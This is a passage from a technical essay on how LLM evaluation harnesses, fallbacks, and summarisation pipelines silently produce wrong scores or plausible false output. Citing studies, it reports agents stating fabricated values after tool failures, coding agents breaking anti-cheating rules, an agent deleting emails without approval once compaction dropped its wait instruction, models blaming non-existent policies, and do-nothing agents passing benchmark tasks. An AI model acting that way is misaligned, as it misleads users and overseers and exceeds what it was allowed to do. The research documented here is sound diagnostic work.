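The default has less than half the judge's error, although it contains no information about the code. It does well because 3 is the median of the human ratings, and no constant has a smaller mean absolute error than the median. The judge does identify the best codebase, but it rates too generously, and subtracting 1 from each of its ratings gives a lower error than the default. The judge's mean absolute error was high mainly because of this generosity, and it barely reflected what the judge got right.

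Wahi states that only a human audit caught the promotion of the empty prompt, but the paper also lists the incident among 13 cases that automatic checks rejected or reversed. Wahi ran the system on internal infrastructure, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures. In a later version of the benchmark, the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 codebases came from a model calibrated on human ratings. None of this affects the arithmetic, which would apply to any harness with the same parser and metric.

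Defaults can also corrupt the reference answers. In another of Wahi's pipelines, code labelled a contract clause as compliant whenever its metadata lacked a certain string. The system then adapted to the false labels, as a later section describes.

### Why every wrong answer became a right one

An LLM judge often returns its verdict as a word, which the harness must convert into a score. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested how often small models give up correct answers to trivia questions when a user objects. In the first graded run, the harness recorded 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters appeared to have answered every question correctly before the user objected.

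The parser searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before it searched for "INCORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser counted every wrong answer as right. Aamir and Bin Adil had read some of the conversations and seen the model make mistakes, so they knew the result was impossible. They changed the parser to match whole words and to look for "INCORRECT" first. They had saved the conversations, so they only had to repeat the grading.

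The same model answered 46.6% of questions correctly in a separate screening of 300, so the 100% was implausible. The bug would have been harder to spot with a stronger model. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly, a parser that reports 100% is wrong by three points, and few readers would question the result.

Aamir and Bin Adil found a related fault in grading answers by searching for the correct one. A model that gives in to the user might generate "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". If the correct answer is Mars, a text search finds the word and marks the reply correct. Grading the replies with an LLM judge instead changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other, raising the measured rate at which the models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points. They checked doubtful verdicts by hand but did not compare the judge with a full set of human labels.

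### Credit for doing nothing

Some agent benchmarks have given credit for empty answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. The τ-bench harness compares the database at the end of the conversation with the expected one and, for some tasks, also checks that the agent's replies contain required text.

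In some of the tasks, the agent should refuse the request, for example because the customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, and often no reply text is required. When none is required, an agent that returns an empty message passes, as does one that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and declines politely. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

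A failed connection to a model could also go unnoticed during a test. If the harness recorded each missing reply as an empty one, a model that never ran would score 38%, which would look ordinary next to the 35%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers to detect such interruptions and stop the evaluation. They also recommend publishing the score of a trivial agent, which only one of the ten benchmarks had done.

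The same paper found a similar problem in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The LLM judge accepted an empty reply for tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

Several groups have since revised τ-bench or its successors:

- *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-bench Verified, which corrects reference answers and clarifies policies in both the airline and the shop tasks.
- Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a "clean" set of 26 of the 50 airline tasks, without those that had faults in their grading or instructions.
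- Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, announced a broad set of fixes that users had suggested.
- Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, reports that the τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the airline's written policies as they were.

A benchmark with better tasks can still give an agent credit for doing nothing, because that credit depends on the scoring rule. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents the scoring in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A March 2026 release added statements for an LLM judge to check in 40 of the 114 shop tasks, but the airline tasks kept the database and required-text checks. Under those two checks, an agent that does nothing still passes any task where the database should not change and no text is required.

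Newer benchmarks can avoid the problem from the start. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, tested an agent that sends one fixed, uninformative reply and calls no tools. That agent passed none of 397 tasks.

### What to do when a score is missing

Every evaluation chain eventually fails to produce some scores, for example because the judge's reply is unreadable, a connection fails or the agent crashes. The programmer can count a missing score as zero, substitute an estimate (imputation), exclude the case or stop the evaluation. If the code doesn't handle missing scores explicitly, the language and library determine which of these happens.

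Let m be the share of scores that are missing, s the average of the scores that are present, and μ the average that the missing cases would have received. The true average is (1 − m)s + mμ. If the code substitutes a value c for each missing score, it reports (1 − m)s + mc instead. The bias is the difference:

bias = m(c − μ)

If a fraction m of the scores is missing and their true mean is μ, counting them as zero biases the average by −mμ. Excluding them gives the same average as replacing each one with s, the mean of the available scores, so the bias is m(s − μ). Both biases depend on μ, which cannot be calculated from the available scores. The reason the scores are missing is usually the best clue to its value.

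Suppose the invented company's judge grades 100 conversations as pass or fail. The harness can read 90 of the verdicts, and 72 of those are passes. The reported pass rate depends on how the code treats the other ten:

| Why ten verdicts are missing | How many deserved a pass | True rate | Count as fail | Exclude | Count as pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's service failed at random | 8 | 80% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
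| The conversations were long and difficult | 5 | 77% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| The assistant crashed and gave no answer | 0 | 72% | 72% | 80% | 82% |

A default score of **zero** is right if the system under test failed, but it unfairly penalises the system if the evaluation failed. In one of Wahi's tests, an agent followed a new prompt and returned a list of findings instead of the usual format. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list. Depending on the harness, such a crash either halted the run or produced a pass rate of 0%, which led the system to discard a good prompt.

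Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had completed the task but the checker had rejected a valid result. In another seven, the task was impossible; one asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. These 23 runs make up 15.3% of the sample. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how many recorded successes were wrong.

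Such errors can be large when they affect one group of tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. They estimate that the broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

A default score of zero is a penalty only on scales where higher is better. If code records a missing error value as zero, it treats an unreadable answer as a perfect one.

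**Imputation** needs a value for c, and Wahi's parser shows what can happen when a programmer picks a convenient one. Substituting the average of the available scores gives the same result as exclusion, but the data then appear complete and vary less than they should, so the average looks more precise than it is. An estimate from similar cases can do better. If long conversations are the ones with missing verdicts, for example, the pass rate of other long conversations can be used. This still assumes that the missing cases resemble the ones the judge could grade.

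**Exclusion** is unbiased if the scores are missing for reasons unrelated to quality, but often the reasons are related. *CrisiLangs* compared two versions of its model, one with emergency guidelines in the prompt and one without. For each version, a native speaker of each language chose the best of three generated warnings for each of 50 events, and could leave an event blank if none was acceptable. The Bulgarian speaker left 13 events blank because of errors in the text for the version with guidelines, and none for the version without.

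Gonella and colleagues printed the number of completed choices in the table and discussed the blanks in the text. If they had published only percentages of the choices made, readers would not have seen those 13 events, which were the clearest sign that the version with guidelines was worse. Even with the corrected tokenizer, that version's ROUGE-L score in Bulgarian was slightly higher than the other version's, at 0.283 against 0.281.

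Excluding unreadable outputs also distorts comparisons between systems. If one model produces unreadable output for the hardest questions, it gets an easier test than its competitor. Scoring both models only on the questions that both answered gives them the same test, but still leaves out the questions that one of them failed to answer.

A separate category keeps this information. Aamir and Bin Adil recorded cases in which a model withdrew a correct answer without giving another. These made up 8.2% of cases for one model and 1.4% for the other. The two models switched to a wrong answer at similar rates, 43.1% and 41.8%. Counting the withdrawals as wrong answers would have made the first model seem more easily swayed, although the two differed mainly in how often they withdrew an answer without replacing it.

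**Stopping** the run produces no false number, and it is the right response when a whole service is down. It is wasteful if one unreadable reply discards a night of results, and programmers who have lost a few nights that way are likely to add a default. Stopping can also bias published results towards easier test sets if difficult sets cause more crashes and the team publishes only the runs that finish.

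A team can often avoid the choice by reporting a range. The pass rate is 72% if all ten missing verdicts count as fails and 82% if they all count as passes. If the other 90 verdicts are right, the true rate lies between these figures, whatever caused the gaps. If the company would release the assistant even at 72%, it can ignore the missing verdicts. If it would release at 82% but not at 72%, someone has to read the ten conversations.

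## How fallbacks and error messages turn into plausible output

A silent default usually replaces one number with another. Code can make the same kind of substitution with text, and the result is harder to spot once a language model has built on it. This happens in three steps:

1. A component fails, for example because a service times out.
2. A fallback (a substitute path, such as cached data or a simpler model) or a logging routine puts something of the right shape where the data should be.
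3. A model further along the pipeline receives it as data and generates fluent text from it.

Wu calls the result "fail-plausible" and documents four cases. The worst of them began with a single malformed character.

### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

Every night, Wu's assistant looks for common themes in about 290 notes. One set of model calls extracts "signals" from the notes, and a later call combines these into a digest for the owner. One night the job went wrong as follows:

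1. Text scraped from the web contained a stray surrogate, a fragment of a character code that is invalid on its own.
2. The code that was writing the request to the model hit an error at that character and stopped, which left the request incomplete.
3. The adapter, the component that passes requests to the model, rejected the request with HTTP status 400, the code for a bad request.
4. A logging function in the extraction step printed the error message to standard output.
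5. The script that had called this step saved its standard output as the extracted signals. The cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The later call asked a model to find themes in these signals. It generated a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models).
7. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

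Up to the third link this was an ordinary error, and the adapter reported it correctly. The fourth and fifth links turned the error message into data. A command-line program has two output channels, standard output for results and standard error for diagnostics. In a shell script, `signals=$(command)` saves only standard output. The logging function printed the error message there, so the script saved it as if it were a result.

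The most important repair was adding `>&2` to a print command. This sends the command's text to standard error, so the script no longer saved the message and the model never received it. Wu also removed stray surrogates, changed how the code handles encoding errors and added warnings to the prompt. Removing surrogates prevents only this trigger, whereas the redirection keeps every message from that function out of the data, whatever caused it.

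Even with the redirection, failed extractions stay invisible unless some code counts and reports them. A failed extraction now contributes nothing, so the digest would cover fewer notes.

### A review that no model wrote

Fallback code can produce false text without a model. Wu's assistant also produces a weekly review, which a model is supposed to write. When the model call failed, a fallback filtered lines out of the source material and returned the leftover headings as the review. The job then wrote `"llm": true` in its status file, as it did whether or not the model had worked.

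The headings looked enough like a review to pass casual inspection for weeks. Any monitor that relied on the status file would have recorded a successful model call. Wu found six faults in this job, each making the others harder to see. Setting the status from the result of the call would have removed one of them with almost no effort.

### Old profiles and skipped steps

Fallbacks can also supply real data that is out of date or incomplete. In one of two production cases that Pandey describes, a customer-profile service began to time out occasionally. The system substituted cached or default values, which had the right structure but lacked critical fields. The next step treated the profiles as complete and applied its eligibility rules as usual, so it wrongly approved some requests. The logs recorded no failures. Engineers could find the problem only by comparing when the profile service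 was slow with when the decisions shifted.

The other system had 100 to 150 milliseconds to make each decision. Under heavy load, the steps that fetched extra information slowed down, and a timer switched the system to a simpler model working from partial inputs. This fallback kept response times within the limit, with few errors, but the outputs became more generic and sometimes wrong. The dashboard displayed only response time, so it didn't show the drop in quality.

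*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) shows how an average can hide errors of this kind. In one test, a system answered 15.6% of questions from cached results, and 29.2% of those answers were wrong when a fresh search would have been right. These errors affected about 4.6% of all questions, so overall accuracy was still 95.5%. The answers had changed for 10,000 of the 43,453 test questions, which is probably a larger share than an ordinary service would get.

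### How an early mistake gains support

In another of Pandey's cases, a pipeline identifying a client from partial details chose a near-duplicate record with high confidence. The next step fetched that record's profile, and the one after applied risk rules to it. Every step passed its own checks because each was correct for the input it received. The final output contained an identity, a matching profile and a matching risk assessment, which looked like three pieces of evidence but all depended on the first match. Pandey calls this a "coherence illusion".

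Pandey proposes a score for detecting this kind of failure. The code finds the first step with confidence below a threshold and averages the confidence of the steps after it. In a simulated five-step pipeline, the first step had a confidence of 0.31 and the other four averaged 0.875. The average for the whole pipeline was 0.762, which looks acceptable. But if those numbers were accurate probabilities, the output would be right at most 31% of the time, barring luck, because the later steps all depend on the first.

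However, the score would have missed the case that inspired it, because the real pipeline chose the wrong client with high confidence and no step would have fallen below the threshold. A better safeguard for that case would be to check the match against information that did not depend on it, such as a date of birth the client provides when asked.

### How an error loses its cause

Sometimes an error reaches a person without the information needed to act on it. Wu calls this dilution. Two days in a row, the assistant's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider had been failing, so a circuit breaker (code that stops sending requests to a failing service) had switched traffic to a backup provider. Jobs earlier in the day had used up the backup's free quota.

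The backup provider had stated this in its response. The adapter wrapped the response in a general 502 error, the proxy behind it read only the error's short description, and the client reduced that to a number and a phrase. Each step is common practice, but together they removed the one fact the owner needed. This wasn't strictly a silent failure, since an alert did arrive. But error messages in these systems often go to another model, and a bare "502" in that model's context is the kind of input that led to the platform crisis.

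Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, looked for the same loss in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Mehan deliberately triggered 21 failures on ten servers. The machine-readable fields marked 18 of them as failures. The other three were formatted as successes, and only the accompanying prose revealed the failure. The fields never identified a specific cause, while the prose did in 19 cases. The sample is small, Mehan classified the responses alone, and it contains no timeouts or rate limits.

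### What models do with failed, empty and partial results

Several experiments have tested whether models handle an explicit error better than a plausible substitute. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, isolated the effect most directly. They gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made one tool call return a faulty result. The fault occurred at the same point each time, and only its content varied:

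| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents could still answer correctly because every task had another route to the data. They gave fewer than half as many false answers, and more correct ones, when a tool explicitly refused than when it returned partial data. In a typical failure, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The benefit of a refusal over partial data depended on the model, with false answers falling from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

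In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested models with tools that never returned a usable value, so the only right response was to report the failure. They counted two kinds of bad response: stating an unsupported value and inventing a reason for withholding one. When the tool's status field read "error", the main model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced neither. When the status read "ok", it gave a bad response 45.3% of the time if the value was redacted, 18.6% if the data was stale, 8.1% if the result was empty and 3.5% if it was truncated.

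Truncated data is therefore the safest fault in this group and the most dangerous in Kaynar and colleagues' study. The difference probably depends on whether the result looks complete. Sethi and colleagues cut the text off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas half a sales table still adds up to a total.

Reported fabrication rates also depend on what counts as a fabrication. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports that 56.6% of responses to empty or malformed results were fabrications, far more than in the other studies. But it counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication when the tool returned an empty list, which is also what many working systems return when there are no transactions. A model that sees only the empty list cannot tell whether the tool failed or there were no transactions.

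Singh also found that adding a sentence about privacy and data security to the prompt raised the share of responses that blamed a non-existent policy from 1 in 396 to 15 in 380. An operator who reads such a refusal has no reason to look for a broken tool.

Larger models have the same weakness. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with planted faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked and 49% when one call returned a temporary error message. It completed 5.75% when one call returned a correctly formatted but wrong result, although repeating the call would have produced the right data. Models released since then may do better.

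Prompts help with some of these faults:

- A warning that tools might fail, with advice on recovery, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success after a temporary wrong result from 5.75% to 27.75%.
- Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but with partial data they went from 38% to 40%.
- Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, asked two models to check every result. They noticed plausible wrong values about as often as before, in roughly 60% of trials.
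- Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line reading either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. Bad responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

The last finding is impressive, but every tool result in that benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the required line would lead a model to reject good data. It also gives no reason to expect the line to help much with a half-complete sales table, since a model that hasn't detected the gap would write "OK".

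*SSCBench* (2026) cautions that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome may differ in what the agent could have found out, because a later tool call sometimes reveals the truth. The rate of false answers in any such test therefore depends partly on how often its tasks give the agent a chance to discover the truth.

### When a fallback is worth having

A system need not stop whenever a component fails. Users often prefer a slightly old answer to none, and agents do worse when they lose a tool. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task without faults ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. When a tool disappeared, the agent reached the fault-free result only 39.9% of the time. A single timeout was just as visible but made little difference (59.6%), which suggests that the drop came from losing the tool and not from the error message.

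Visible errors can also mislead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts that occur after a server has begun or completed an action. An agent that repeats the request might file the same expense claim twice. Models also often respond badly to the errors they receive. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that after a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right action. Adding a note that explained the error and what to do next raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 10 to 14 percentage points.

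A rough calculation shows when a silent fallback makes sense. Let p be the probability that the substitute leads to a wrong result, L the cost of a wrong result that nobody notices, and C the cost of giving no result. If a correct substitute is as good as fresh data, the fallback is better on average when

pL < C

Suppose a company's assistant uses a cached copy of the canteen menu when the menu service is down. An outdated menu does little harm, so the fallback is reasonable. Now suppose the assistant approves expense claims using cached budgets, 5% of those approvals are wrong, and each wrong one costs €500. The expected loss is €25 per approval, far more than the €2 it might cost to make the employee wait.

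But p changes over time. A cached budget may be nearly always right an hour into an outage and often wrong after a week, and a silent fallback hides how long the outage has lasted. Availability is therefore a reason to have a fallback, but not to conceal its use. Perhaps the one reason to conceal it is that warnings annoy users, but a system can record the substitution without showing every user a warning.

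### Designs that keep both

Pandey recommends that every tool call end in one of three states: SUCCESS, PARTIAL (valid in form but incomplete) or FAILED. Suppose an employee asks the invented assistant which of her claims are unpaid, and the expense system doesn't respond. The harness could return last night's copy of the data, marked PARTIAL, with the time of the copy and a note that today's claims are missing. The model can then give a useful, correctly dated answer, and ordinary code can refuse to approve a payment when the state is PARTIAL.

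A FAILED result must also differ from the result of a successful search that found nothing. Wu's system could not distinguish the two during the 60-day backup failure, so its diagnostic tools now attach the label `sandbox_denied` when the operating system refuses access.

Some designs record more than a state. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) replaces free-text errors with a record of the error's category, its severity, whether a retry makes sense and any partial output. Such fields may help ordinary code more than they help models. When Mehan added a cause code to the failure messages, two small models chose the preferred response no more often than before. By design, a simple program that looked up the code in a table was right every time.

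Pandey also turns the states into a monitoring score:

score = 1 − PRR × (1 + max(ρ, 0))

PRR is the share of calls that are PARTIAL, and ρ is the correlation between slow responses and falling decision quality. In a simulation, PRR rose from 4% to 58% and the score fell from 0.94 to 0.11, while accuracy fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. But the formula ignores FAILED calls, so a service that failed every time would score a perfect 1. A team would have to read the score alongside the error rate. The states also depend on some component detecting the problem. Fallback code can always label its own output, but a tool that returns half a table will report SUCCESS unless it also states how many rows to expect.

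Provenance labels, which record where text came from and when, address a related problem. In one of Wu's incidents, a model given an unlabelled list of the day's relevant papers generated an announcement that the owner's project had released a new version. The papers were real, but the context didn't explain why they were included. Wu's system now labels each source with one of five credibility levels.

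A date on retrieved data allows someone to identify when it is stale. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested whether AI search services answer from old copies of web pages. Anthropic's service did so in 20 cases, which the researchers could establish partly because its replies include the time it fetched each page. Three other services didn't provide fetch times, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish their stale answers from ordinary mistakes.

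The platform crisis shows why data and diagnostics need separate channels. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) likewise recommends that MCP servers communicating through standard output print only protocol messages there and send logs to standard error.

Conversations need a similar separation between automatic alerts and ordinary messages. Wu's system once saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question about software architecture, and the model answered with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. The system now tags such alerts and removes them before it builds the model's context. The filter must not remove errors from the agent's own tool calls, because the agent needs them to report that a task has failed.

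## What repeated summarisation loses and adds

A summary can be wrong even when every component has worked and every input is true. A summariser has to leave out most of its source before it is clear which details readers will need. It may also join the remaining facts in ways the source doesn't support. When a pipeline summarises its own summaries, each new pass works from the previous summary rather than the original source.

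### Four designs

| Design | How it works | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The model receives the whole text and generates one summary | The model may overlook a detail in a long text, or add a connection the text doesn't make |
| Map-reduce | The model summarises each chunk separately (map), and a later call combines the results (reduce) | The map step can cut a claim off from a qualification in another chunk. The reduce step works without the original, so it can merge two people's views or invent a common theme |
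| Rolling summary | The model revises one running summary as new text arrives | Each revision rewrites the oldest material again |
| Compaction | When an agent's context is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a summary | The agent acts on the summary, so a dropped instruction no longer restrains it |

The invented company's Friday digest is a multi-layer map-reduce pipeline, and Wu's nightly job is a simpler one. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, is standard in coding agents. It usually starts when the context is 90–95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The harness may keep the full history in storage, but the model no longer receives whatever the summary omits, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that errors in the summary can't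 be detected from the compacted text alone.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose an employee tells the assistant: "Priya in HR thinks temporary staff can probably carry over five days' leave this year, if their manager agrees." A summary could get this wrong in four ways:

| Error | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Priya in HR thinks temporary staff can probably carry over five days' leave this year. | The condition is missing |
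| Unsupported addition | Priya in HR thinks temporary staff can probably carry over five days' leave this year, if their manager agrees, and must use it by March. | The employee mentioned no deadline |
| Overgeneralisation | Priya in HR thinks staff can carry over five days' leave, if their manager agrees. | A tentative view about some staff this year now covers all staff every year |
| Lost attribution | Temporary staff can probably carry over five days' leave this year, if their manager agrees. | One person's opinion reads like company policy |

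Dropping a word or two is often enough to make a summary overgeneralise. Overgeneralisation deserves a separate name from omission because it leaves a broader claim than the source made, whereas an ordinary omission can leave every remaining claim intact.

### How often models make these errors

Some of the best evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where AI scribes turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In the paper's census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two products also added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls.

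*OmitEHR* (2026) tested a tool that flags possible omissions in model-written summaries of hospital records. Across 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. That average includes any omission that either of two clinicians confirmed, but not those the tool missed.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the main study of overgeneralisation. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A conclusion counted as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, stated a result in the present tense or recommended an action. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, an excess of 45 percentage points. Depending on the prompt, the excess ranged from 26 to 73 points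 for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, and from −1 to 20 points for the Claude models.

One abstract reported that certain weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Other overgeneralisations are much milder, such as changing "was associated" to "is associated". But medical experts' summaries of the same articles did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, and the models' odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times the experts'. Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled their odds of overgeneralising overall, although it reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's excess from 11 points to 4.

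Those models date from March 2025 or earlier. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several newer ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, on rewriting single sentences. On average, 30% to 49% of rewrites changed how certain the claim sounded, depending on the model. The share reached 75% when models rewrote scientific findings as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Another model judged the certainty, and human raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. One possible cause, raised in *Generics in science communication* (2026), is that models overrate the credibility of general claims.

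AI assistants often lose attribution when answering questions about the news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from four assistants. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers, with accuracy in 20% and with missing context in 14%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%. In one answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as fact and linked to an unrelated newspaper video.

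These answers date from May and June 2025. The sourcing category also includes answers that cite nothing, and the assistants had to find their own sources, so the figures cover failures of retrieval as well as summarisation.

### The release that never happened

Wu's assistant invented a software release from an accurate but unlabelled list of papers. The version number in the announcement was real, but it appeared only in the project's internal changelog. The model also invented the source tag that the digest gave for the news.

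Unlike in the "platform crisis", nothing had failed earlier in the pipeline, so filtering out error messages would not have helped. Besides labelling its sources, Wu's system now gives models a list of forbidden phrases taken from past fabrications, including this announcement. It also requires them to mark how strong the evidence is for any claim that connects different fields. Wu reports that the targeted kinds of fabrication fell by 53% to 92% in one job. The list probably does little to prevent new fabrications, but the labels give models the explanation they lacked when they produced this one.

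### The arithmetic of repetition

If an instruction survives each compaction with probability p, regardless of what happened before, it survives n compactions with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, the chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If an agent has five such instructions and each survives independently of the others, the chance that it still has all five after ten compactions is 0.60⁵ ≈ 0.08.

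Two experiments show how far real losses depart from this formula. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access, and counted how many were missing from each summary. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project constraints in a simulated conversation and compacted it three times. The last column below applies the loss in the first compaction to every later one:

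| Experiment | Compactions | Share left | Share left if losses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues | 1 | 69% | |
| | 10 | 36% | 3% |
| Zahn and Chana | 1 | 91% | |
| | 2 | 62% | 83% |
| | 3 | 46% | 75% |

More of the rules survived in Salle and colleagues' experiment than the formula predicts, probably because the average combines very different models. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.51 of the three rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73. The rules also tended to disappear together, and 80% of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries contained none of them.

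If half of all instructions always survive and the other half survive each compaction with probability 0.9, the average survival rate for one compaction is still 0.95. All the losses come from the second half, and after ten compactions the average is (1 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.60 if every instruction had a 0.95 chance of surviving each compaction.

Zahn and Chana, by contrast, found that later compactions did more damage than the first. The first pass could shorten the text ninefold by removing chatter, but later passes probably had little left to cut except the constraints. The model then used ordinary defaults instead, with no sign of uncertainty. These figures are averages of five runs, and Zahn and Chana use them to promote their own memory system.

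Distortions can also accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of Belem and colleagues' medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, the figure after five would have been 67%. The actual figure may be lower because many of the sentences had no hedge to remove, and a model can remove a hedge only once.

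### Instructions that agents lose

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a user message told it to continue, without approving any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 28 of those 30. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

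Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. They kept more when the history was short, when the instruction came near the end of the history, or when the user repeated it. This variation is another reason a single survival probability is misleading.

Salle and colleagues found a much higher rate in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. Differences between the studies could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used open-weight models and inserted instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, many stitched together from separate conversations. The coding sessions came from Claude Code, and their constraints included descriptions of the product itself.

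That last difference matters because the losses were uneven. Summaries dropped 6% of the constraints on what to build, but 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but an instruction such as "Don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these losses. In Salle and colleagues' tests, compacting earlier barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the rules were disappearing. Agents sometimes cheated by breaking the rules, but they began doing so before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how the cheating started.

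Summarising an agent's history can also remove the record of what it has already done. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that require many tool calls. The model repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with summaries. When the researchers deleted only the record of the latest call, the model immediately repeated that call 48.8% of the time, up from 3.3%. It still repeated calls in more than half of runs when the summaries listed every past call, so a model may not use information even when a summary keeps it.

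Wang and colleagues had a small model copy instructions from each user message into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of responses that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to between 93% and 96%. This works because the instructions no longer have to share the summary's limited space with other content.

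### Why overlap and fluency scores miss these errors

ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the words it shares in order with a reference, gives "probably" no more weight than any other word. If the reference is "Temporary staff can probably carry over five days", a summary that drops only "probably" keeps seven of the eight words and scores 0.93. A faithful paraphrase, "Temps will likely be able to roll over five days", scores 0.33.

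The reference may also be wrong. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public datasets against the consultation transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy. This is a strict standard, since a good clinical note can leave out some of what a patient says.

A fluency score depends only on how well the summary reads. Removing a condition or a name often makes a sentence smoother, so the score may even rise.

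### Checking each claim against the source

A faithfulness check splits the summary into claims and looks for support for each one in the source. An LLM judge usually does both steps. The check can catch an invented deadline, and also overgeneralisation if the judge compares the qualifiers as well as the topic.

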